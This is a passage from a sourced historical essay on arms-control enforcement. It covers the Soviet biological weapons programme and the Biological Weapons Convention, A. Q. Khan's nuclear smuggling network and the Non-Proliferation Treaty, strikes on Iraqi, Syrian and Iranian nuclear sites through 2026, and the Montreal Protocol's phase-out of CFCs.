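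The British draft of the treaty seems not to have included on-site verification, although Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators had cut it from the draft, along with a ban on research. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the minister George Thomson said the draft did not provide for inspecting biological installations, because inspection would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states". The draft did expressly ban use, and it included a procedure for complaints about use that involved the UN Secretary-General. Another minister, Joseph Godber, named these as the main differences between the British draft and the final one (Hansard, 1971).

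The lack of a ban on use worried Henry Hainworth, the British ambassador at the talks. He argued that if countries kept the right to retaliate that they had reserved under the Geneva Protocol, parties might become suspicious of one another's innocent work. (The parties have since agreed that any use breaks the treaty.) France objected to the lack of inspection. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* records that the French delegate warned of "disarmament without control" and said a state could not simply trust other powers where its security was at stake. France refused to sign, passed its own law banning germ weapons, and did not join the treaty until 1984.

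A party to the treaty that suspects cheating may complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No government did so for half a century, until Russia accused the United States in 2022 of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia on the complaint.

### A scientist and a general

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, the year it joined the Geneva Protocol. By the late 1960s the programme was small and making little progress. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests this was partly because most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. The other reason it suggests is that Soviet biology was weak, because until 1964 the leadership had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Igor Domaradskij,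 a scientist in the later programme, claimed that the military command had considered closing the old one.

Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov ran the Soviet biological weapons service. A military doctor, he had organised the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov during the Second World War and had been Stalin's health minister. Like Amos Fries in 1919, he needed to save his service. Critics in the defence ministry complained that it was not "solving problems". Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons may have strengthened their case, since the Americans had apparently concluded that the weapons were of little military use.

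The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to help Soviet laboratories catch up with Western ones, which were far ahead in learning to splice genes. He was also a skilled politician. He had joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. A former student recalled that he impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the party's leader, with his imagination and knowledge.

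Several scientists who worked in the programme said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons. He supposedly remarked that the party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon, though Zilinskas allows that the remark may be apocryphal. If the account is right, the most effective promoter of the largest germ weapons programme in history mainly wanted something other than weapons. In that case, asking whether he was a militarist would not have helped an official judge his advice.

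Vladimir Pasechnik, who later directed one of the programme's institutes, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov argued in it that national defence required modern biotechnology, and he modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme. He had a promising science to offer but no military post. Zilinskas thinks that he convinced Smirnov, who needed a reason to keep his directorate in the General Staff, and that Smirnov then took the case to the other generals.

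### How the proposal got through

Brezhnev was unlikely to examine the programme closely. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior war planner, remembered him trembling when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons. Brezhnev let the defence minister say what forces the country needed, and Vitaly Tsygichko, a Soviet defence analyst, said the Politburo offered no serious challenge. Officials used the phrase "there is an opinion" when they learned what Brezhnev favoured, and then carried it out without asking questions.

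Soviet military intelligence had an interest in what it reported about the United States, and it often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff. The General Staff passed the figures to the Politburo and obtained money for the projects it liked. In the Soviet version of events, Nixon had closed the army's germ laboratories only to move the work into universities and companies. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former army laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial, but no tour of those buildings could have disproved the claim that the work had moved elsewhere.

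Secrecy kept out most of the people who might have objected. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Many of the bodies that normally examined new weapons took no part. By contrast, the hydrogen bomb's opponents in 1949 knew about the proposed weapon.

A top-secret edict followed in 1971. It gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that answered to Smirnov's new 15th Directorate. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry, which was presumably what Ovchinnikov had wanted all along.

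Evangelista's finding that the Soviet leadership initiated new weapons does not fit this case very well. A scientist and a general seem to have pressed the idea on that leadership, and they cited a foreign threat to do it, as American promoters did.

### What is documented and what is inferred

All the Soviet papers on this decision remain closed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's review of the standard history by Zilinskas and Leitenberg, reports that the two interviewed about a dozen scientists who had taken part in the programme. None of the scientists had the clearance to know what the leadership had discussed. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and relied on what friends at the Academy told him.

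The evidence for Ovchinnikov's role is still fairly good. Nearly all the interviewees named him as the most influential advocate. The current director of his old institute, who admires him, also credits him with persuading the leadership to fund what the director calls "biosecurity" work.

The argument about Smirnov's tactics is much weaker. Zilinskas infers that Smirnov used intelligence reports to win over doubters, and says that two articles on genetic weapons had "undoubtedly" reached Smirnov. One of them appeared in 1977, at least five years too late to have influenced the decision. Zilinskas is also inconsistent about who made the decision. He first reasons that the Politburo delegated the question to the General Staff, but later writes that the Politburo itself chose to expand the programme.

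Sources disagree about when Moscow secretly ordered the programme enlarged. Zilinskas and Leitenberg date the order to 1971, when Soviet diplomats were still finishing the treaty, while NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* dates it to 1973, after the Soviet Union had signed. In either case, the Soviet Union was running a programme that the Convention banned when it ratified the Convention in 1975.

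The United States may have encouraged the Soviet programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and germ weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret American programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concludes that the deception made no difference, because no Soviet official he interviewed supported the idea and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he obtained. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about 1971. We can say only that the American messages supported what Soviet promoters were already claiming.

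### What the programme produced

At its height the programme had 40 to 50 facilities, by Leitenberg's count, in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and in Biopreparat. NTI estimates that it employed about 65,000 people. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but the stockpile still held only traditional strains with no genetic modifications. After almost twenty years, Ovchinnikov's new science had added no weapons to the arsenal. According to Leitenberg, the bombers meant to carry the weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles, although NTI reports a doctrine of attacking American cities with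 biological weapons alongside nuclear ones. Some of the scientists thought the real target was China. Neither historian could establish what the weapons were for, so Smirnov's critics in the ministry may have had a point.

### Exposure

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. At least 77 people fell ill and at least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some outside scientists, including Meselson, found the Soviet story plausible. He could not lead a team to the city until 1992. The team interviewed survivors, studied the records and concluded that the spores had come from the plant. The dispute had lasted thirteen years, mainly because outsiders could not investigate on site.

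Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. (Leitenberg dates the defection to October, Zilinskas to March.) From May 1990 to July 1991, American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times. They did so mostly in private to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was also negotiating over German reunification and nuclear missiles. Gorbachev told them the programme did not exist. According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers prove that he knew it did, though his military officials were lying to him about parts of it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek, recalled that when he delivered the official Soviet denial to a deputy foreign minister, the minister told him that nothing in it was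 true.

Early in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed, and in April he ordered it to stop. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but never did. In a clear case of regulatory capture, some of them took charge of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

That September Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological sites. Visits to other sites went ahead. But the agreement let each side visit the other's sites, and Russian negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also wanted all definitions and procedures settled before anyone entered a Russian military site. The talks had failed by 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest long before, and by Leitenberg's account he ignored repeated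 appeals from President Bill Clinton.

Paying to convert the sites worked better than diplomacy. American and European programmes funded the conversion of Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave outsiders access to them. Leitenberg found that almost no weapons knowledge or material had leaked from these sites to other countries. Three defence ministry institutes stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet Union had done only defensive work. Since 2021, the US State Department has stated that Russia has an offensive programme.

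### Would inspectors have stopped it?

If the treaty had required inspections, Moscow would probably not have signed. A dispute over a handful of inspections had already stopped Kennedy and Khrushchev from agreeing on a complete nuclear test ban, and a biological treaty would have needed visits to dozens of laboratories. If Moscow had not signed, the programme would have been legal unless the Soviet Union used the weapons in war.

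Even if the Soviet Union had signed an agreement allowing inspections, inspectors would have struggled to prove a violation. Biopreparat was built to deceive visitors. Its institutes did some real civilian work, and staff who asked about the rest were told it was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with about 4,200 employees, only some 30 people were cleared to know its full purpose. When Western experts toured Soviet sites in 1991, their hosts lied about what they were seeing. Suspicious equipment would have proved little, because the same biotechnology has civilian and military uses.

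The size of the programme would have been harder to explain, because a country does not need several idle plants that can make thousands of tons of anthrax and other agents to develop vaccines. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with sweeping powers in Iraq noticed imports that the government could not account for, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, so it could not simply send the inspectors home, as Moscow could have.

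The best evidence that inspection would have mattered comes from the Politburo papers. In November 1986 the leadership began discussing whether to destroy its biological stockpile, apparently because the planned chemical weapons treaty was likely to bring foreign inspectors. It intended to keep the rest of the programme, including the research, and the destruction seems to have started only in 1989. Zilinskas also lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the original decision. With inspectors in the country, the promoters would have had to argue for a smaller programme or for accepting a much greater risk of being caught.

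Inspection would probably have exposed the programme years earlier and kept it smaller, but it probably would not have ended it. Western governments had a defector's detailed account from 1989, yet Gorbachev still resisted fifteen approaches about the programme. Those governments had no good way to enforce the treaty against a nuclear power whose cooperation they needed on other matters.

### Attempts to add verification

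In 1986 the Convention's parties agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and defensive research. Moscow repeated in its declarations that it had only a defensive programme. A special conference in September 1994 gave negotiators a mandate to strengthen the treaty, and they worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would put defence and business secrets at risk without catching a determined cheat. Drug companies also worried about their secrets, whereas the chemical industry had helped to negotiate inspections of its own plants. The objection about cheating had some force, given how well Biopreparat had hidden its work. Other governments had also held up the talks, including some that now call for them to resume.

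In December 2022 the parties to the Convention set up a working group to consider new measures on compliance and verification, some of which might be binding. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it could not agree even on less contentious plans for a scientific review body and a fund for cooperation. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention using an AI verification system. As of 2026 the Convention still has no inspectors, only a small administrative support unit in Geneva. Its next review conference is due by 2027.

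## The Khan network: one engineer, a state programme and a black market

The ban on spreading nuclear weapons has inspectors, unlike the ban on biological weapons, but Abdul Qadeer Khan mostly worked in places they had no right to inspect.

Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO was a contractor to URENCO, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Enrichment plants can also make uranium for bombs, so anyone from another country needed the three governments' approval to see URENCO's secrets. Albright writes in *Peddling Peril* that FDO avoided asking for approval by assuring security officers that Khan would see only low-level information. His colleagues liked him and soon ignored the limit. In 1974 he was translating secret German documents, and the firm let him take papers home. *Part 1* (2021), an online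 summary of a British government file on the affair, puts much of the blame on Dutch security.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help Pakistan respond. Bhutto wrote in the margin, "He seems to be talking sense", and the two met in Karachi that December.

Bhutto already wanted Pakistan to have a bomb, and had told scientists so in January 1972, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He had given the job to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission under Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation), which was trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb. A. Q. Khan proposed uranium enrichment when the plutonium plan was in trouble. Unlike Truman's advisers in 1949, Pakistan's official experts supported the proposal. Munir Khan had a diplomat in Brussels check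 A. Q. Khan's claims, and early in 1975 recommended a secret enrichment programme.

Khan may have been spying before he wrote the letter. The British file records no grounds for thinking that he collected information for Pakistan before 1975. But according to a secret Dutch report cited by Albright, an employee of URENCO's Dutch partner found in 1974 that Khan had been making inquiries at its German and Swiss suppliers. URENCO officials guessed that Pakistan had recruited him early, while Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him.

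The Dutch had a chance to stop Khan. In August 1975 a Pakistani official tried to buy a specialised component from the firm Emerson, which raised the alarm. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a letter from British files, records that the Dutch mentioned the approach at a security meeting in October and that nobody proposed further action. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and he left for Pakistan in December.

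Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, later said he had worried about URENCO's secrets reaching American and Japanese competitors, not about proliferation. In 2005 he also said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Both accounts could be true, though the second is more convenient for Lubbers. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in absentia to four years in prison, but he won on appeal.

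### A laboratory of his own

Khan first worked under the atomic energy commission and complained to Bhutto that it was slow. In 1976 Bhutto gave him a separate laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which answered to a small board of senior officials instead of the commission. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto the next year and later had him hanged, but Khan kept his access to the country's leader. *Bhutto, GIK and Kahuta*, an account in The News that is evidently Khan's own, describes his late-evening meetings with Zia about progress at Kahuta. In 1981 Zia renamed the laboratory after him.

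Zia played the heads of the two institutions against each other, backing first Khan and then Munir Khan, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Eisenhower also used rival scientists to check each other's claims, but his scientists could call on outside reviewers. In Pakistan, almost everyone who could assess Kahuta worked there or for its competitor, whose criticism was easy to dismiss as jealousy. Talat Masood, a general who later ran defence production, recalled that Khan bought things off the shelf and presented them to civil and military leaders as his own hard work (The Friday Times' *Abdul Qadeer Khan the sinner and the saint*).

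Masood's complaint is fair, but Pakistan needed to buy abroad. Khan wrote that making everything at home would have taken so long that the government would have cancelled the project, and Albright agrees. Zia apparently cared mostly about results. According to an official's memoir described in Business Recorder, he decided around the end of 1981 that Munir Khan would never deliver a bomb and that Kahuta would soon have the uranium for one.

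Secrecy also protected Khan. Pakistan had to hide its purchases from foreign customs officers, so he used front companies, middlemen and overseas bank accounts, with little auditing at home. These arrangements made it easy for him to order more than Kahuta needed and sell the surplus. He became famous as the father of the Pakistani bomb, even though the commission's scientists built the devices that Pakistan tested in 1998. By then he was a national hero, which would have made it hard for any government to arrest him.

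Washington had its own reasons to tolerate Pakistan's nuclear programme. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Pakistan became the route for arming the Afghan resistance.

### The sales and the exposure

From about 1987 Khan's network sold Iran designs and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the 1990s it supplied North Korea, which was selling missiles to Pakistan. Libya wanted a complete weapons programme, including a bomb design, for $100 million, according to an article reposted by anuraglall (2007). Khan relied on engineers and businessmen he had known in Europe. A partner in Dubai, B. S. A. Tahir, arranged for a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts.

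American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for several years. In October 2003 they had a German ship, the BBC China, diverted to an Italian port, where officials found Malaysian-made parts on their way to Libya. In December Libya gave up its weapons programme and named Khan's laboratory as the supplier. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest until a court freed him. He died in 2021.

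Most of his suppliers also got off lightly. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without trial. A South African court gave Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer, a suspended sentence. Three members of the Tinner family in Switzerland had helped the CIA, and the Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence against them. In 2012 the three accepted a plea bargain that required no more time in custody than they had already served. Prosecution was difficult because the evidence was scattered across many countries, the goods often had innocent uses, and intelligence agencies were protecting their sources.

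### How much did Pakistan's leaders know?

Musharraf maintained that Khan had run a rogue operation. But he had removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001 and made him a government adviser, so he probably suspected something well before the BBC China sailed.

Khan gave a different version in *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*. He wrote that a general had asked him and a colleague to give drawings and components to the Iranians, "probably with the blessings of" the prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, and the army chief, Aslam Beg. The word "probably" greatly weakens the claim that Bhutto and Beg approved. Khan also had a reason to spread the blame, because he wrote the letter to protect himself in case the government turned on him.

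The army's involvement is better judged separately for each customer. The North Korean deals helped the army get missiles, and it is hard to see how cargo moved between Pakistan and North Korea without officers knowing. The Libyan deal looks much more like private business, and Iran falls somewhere in between. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, a history by the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan says A. Q. Khan began as the military's foreign buyer and became a seller for profit. That account could be accurate about A. Q. Khan and still understate the army's involvement.

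Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* includes an American cable from April 2008 in which the politician Asif Ali Zardari says that international inspectors should have direct access to him. Zardari became president that September, but the inspectors still did not get access. The refusal may have protected guilty generals, but Pakistan would have kept its bomb secrets from inspectors anyway.

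### What the treaty forbids

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but may not help others get any. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not ban the use of nuclear weapons, and it leaves testing to other agreements. Any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

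About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, so neither Pakistan's bomb nor Khan's exports violated it. His customers Iran, Libya and (until 2003) North Korea were all parties to the treaty and were therefore in breach.

Enforcement concentrates on fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) because it is much easier to control than knowledge. This material was also the chokepoint in the wartime bomb project. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each state's accounts of its nuclear material against their own measurements, and monitor the material with seals and cameras between visits. These checks, known as safeguards, are meant to reveal a diversion before the state can make a weapon from it.

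Safeguards have two weaknesses. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so a country can legally come close to a bomb and then leave the treaty. And for decades inspectors in practice looked only at what a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had hidden a large programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. Khan's network sold the means to build a plant that inspectors did not know about.

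### Export controls, sanctions and interdiction

India had made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Documents at the National Security Archive describe its "trigger list" of equipment and materials that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. American pressure also led France to drop its plutonium deal with Pakistan.

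Early export controls worked better on whole plants than on parts. Khan could buy a centrifuge plant piece by piece, and many of the pieces were ordinary industrial goods. Governments added items to their control lists as they learned what he was buying, and the network later moved manufacturing to countries with weaker controls. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control exports of such items.

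Seizing goods at sea is difficult. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to release it because they had no legal grounds to keep the cargo. The BBC China interception worked because the ship's German owner cooperated. Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States seven months before that interception, which is often credited with forcing it to disarm. When the talks began, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted an end to sanctions and had just watched the Americans prepare to invade Iraq. The seizure mainly made it harder for him to hide how much he had bought.

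If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. The United States pushed hardest for these sanctions, which helped to produce an agreement in 2015. Iran accepted strict limits and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA kept confirming that Iran was within the main limits, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

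### Nine armed states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John Kennedy told reporters that he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The actual numbers were about six and seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991.

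The treaty is only part of the explanation. Kennedy was warning of what would happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and such forecasts tended to count countries that could build a bomb, whether or not they wanted one. Many of the most likely candidates, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes in the 1970s, and could threaten to withdraw its support if they refused. Other countries found the bomb too expensive, or lost interest when their governments changed, as Argentina and Brazil did.

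States that had already decided against a bomb were also more likely to join the treaty, so the members' good record partly reflects who signed. Still, a government is more likely to decide against a bomb if it is fairly sure its neighbours are not building one, and inspections provide some of that assurance. The treaty and the American alliances probably strengthened each other, and a count of nuclear-armed states cannot separate their effects.

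### Bombing Iraq's reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel expected Iraq to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had put the reactor under safeguards, and the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and that Saddam Hussein started a secret one in response. The new programme pursued uranium enrichment at hidden sites and was well advanced when the 1991 war interrupted it. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam would have wanted a bomb eventually and that an operating reactor would have given him another way to get one. Inspectors backed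 by sanctions and the threat of force dismantled the programme in the 1990s. The United States did not believe this had worked, invaded in 2003, and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor in Syria seems to have worked better, since there is no public evidence that Syria tried again. North Korea had helped build that reactor, and Syria had far less expertise than Iraq. Bombing destroys buildings, so it should set back a country that imported its programme for longer than one that can design a replacement.

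### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's first centrifuges were based on the design that Khan's network sold it, but by 2025 the country had decades of its own experience. On 12 June that year, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

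The bombing also stopped inspectors from monitoring the programme. Iran had just declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium that was a short step from weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check for about eighteen months.

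The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended without a deal. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that began 60 days of negotiations, but American strikes resumed within days, and on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire over (Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026)). On 4 December the American naval blockade was still in place, ships were still being attacked, and oil cost over 30% more than before the war (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

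The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) reports that by mid-June the war had killed more than 3,000 people in Iran, about 3,700 in Lebanon, 26 Israelis and 13 American service members. It also cites a Moody's Analytics estimate that the war had cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion. These deaths and expenses can't all be attributed to non-proliferation, because the war also had other aims.

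Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was wrong about the enrichment plants when he said in December that the United States had achieved none of its targets. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Most of that damage dates from the 12 days of fighting in 2025, and the far costlier war of 2026 seems to have added much less. The 2026 war may have deterred Iran from rebuilding, but inspectors cannot rule out work at places they have not seen. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where inspectors think Iran keeps its uranium.

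Western governments say nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Iran says they cannot return while attacks continue, arguing that wartime inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The argument is self-serving, but any government in Iran's position would have the same worry. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, more than a year after it found the breach. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the move and have vetoes.

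Trump said in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". Iranian leaders may conclude instead that giving up their nuclear programme would make them less safe. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. North Korea kept its programme, and nobody has invaded it. In September members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). If it passes, Iran could give the required three months' notice and then claim that inspectors no longer have any right to ask where the uranium is.

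## Ozone-destroying chemicals: a ban that mostly held

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a safety improvement. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could poison a household or catch fire, and in 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a family of compounds that were neither toxic nor flammable. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also putting CFCs into spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam. The American chemical company DuPont was the largest producer. Unlike Teller or Khan, the makers of CFCs were defending a product that was already in millions of homes, and nobody had known it was dangerous when they started selling it.

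In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, explained the danger. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland had predicted the loss of ozone from the chemistry but had not measured any.

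### A decade of resistance

CFC makers responded by paying for research through the Manufacturing Chemists Association, and aerosol companies set up a Council on Atmospheric Sciences to argue their case. In 1975 a public relations firm arranged an American tour for Richard Scorer, a British professor who called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone a scare story. Companies warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs and $8 billion of business a year. DuPont promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but this committed it to little as long as it could decide which evidence was credible.

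CFC makers still lost the spray-can market. Molina and Rowland called for a boycott when they gave their warning, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a history by the environmental institute IGSD. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. Aerosol manufacturers switched to other propellants, which were usually cheaper.

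Refrigerators and foam were harder to change. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to cap total CFC production, and about 500 producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the cap. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November, and his first appointees at the agency did not pursue the proposal.

Some of the industry's doubts about the science had a real basis. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC use would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. An honest executive could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. But CFC-12, one of the most common types, stays in the air for more than a century, so nobody could quickly undo the damage if that conclusion was wrong.

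### Why DuPont changed sides

In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over its Halley station had fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. In September 1986 the Alliance nevertheless said it would accept international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon endorsed worldwide limits.

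Fear of a stricter national law probably explains most of this first change. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and the settlement set a 1987 deadline for the agency to decide whether to regulate. American producers had already lost their aerosol business at home, while European rivals such as ICI had kept theirs. If new rules were coming, DuPont was better off with a treaty that also bound ICI.

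The company also had commercial reasons. CFCs were a commodity with thin profits and brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Substitutes would sell for several times as much, and few companies had the expertise to make them. A production limit would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs, and Congress taxed them from 1990 partly to capture the windfall profits.

The threat of regulation seems to have produced the substitutes, more than the other way round. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when the threat faded, and resumed it in earnest only in 1986. ICI was pursuing some of the same chemicals. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that DuPont wanted a ban so that it could sell a replacement it already had.

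DuPont's change of position in March 1988 is evidence that science mattered. Three senators had reminded the company of its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, and blamed CFCs for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The market for substitutes had not changed in those three weeks. The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol, the new ozone treaty, by 83 votes to none on 14 March, but DuPont already supported it. The most likely reason for the change is therefore the panel's findings, and perhaps the fear of lawsuits that came with them.

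So determined promoters do not always win, although DuPont was less determined than some. It could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, as other firms did when they gave up gas weapons, whereas Fries's gas service had almost nothing else to offer. By comparison, American strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they liked as much as methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide later added to the treaty. They won exemptions that let the country use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005, the year the ban was supposed to take effect.

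### How the Montreal Protocol works

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. American negotiators had wanted cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community, whose producers were less willing to change, had wanted only a cap on production capacity. The two sides settled on a freeze at 1986 levels, followed by a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998.

The treaty limits production and consumption, and it defines consumption as

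production + imports − exports.

The Montreal Protocol does not ban owning CFCs or running an old refrigerator, so inspectors never had to search homes. Each chemical counts toward a country's limit in proportion to the ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, as 0.8, so a country could start with whichever cuts were cheapest.

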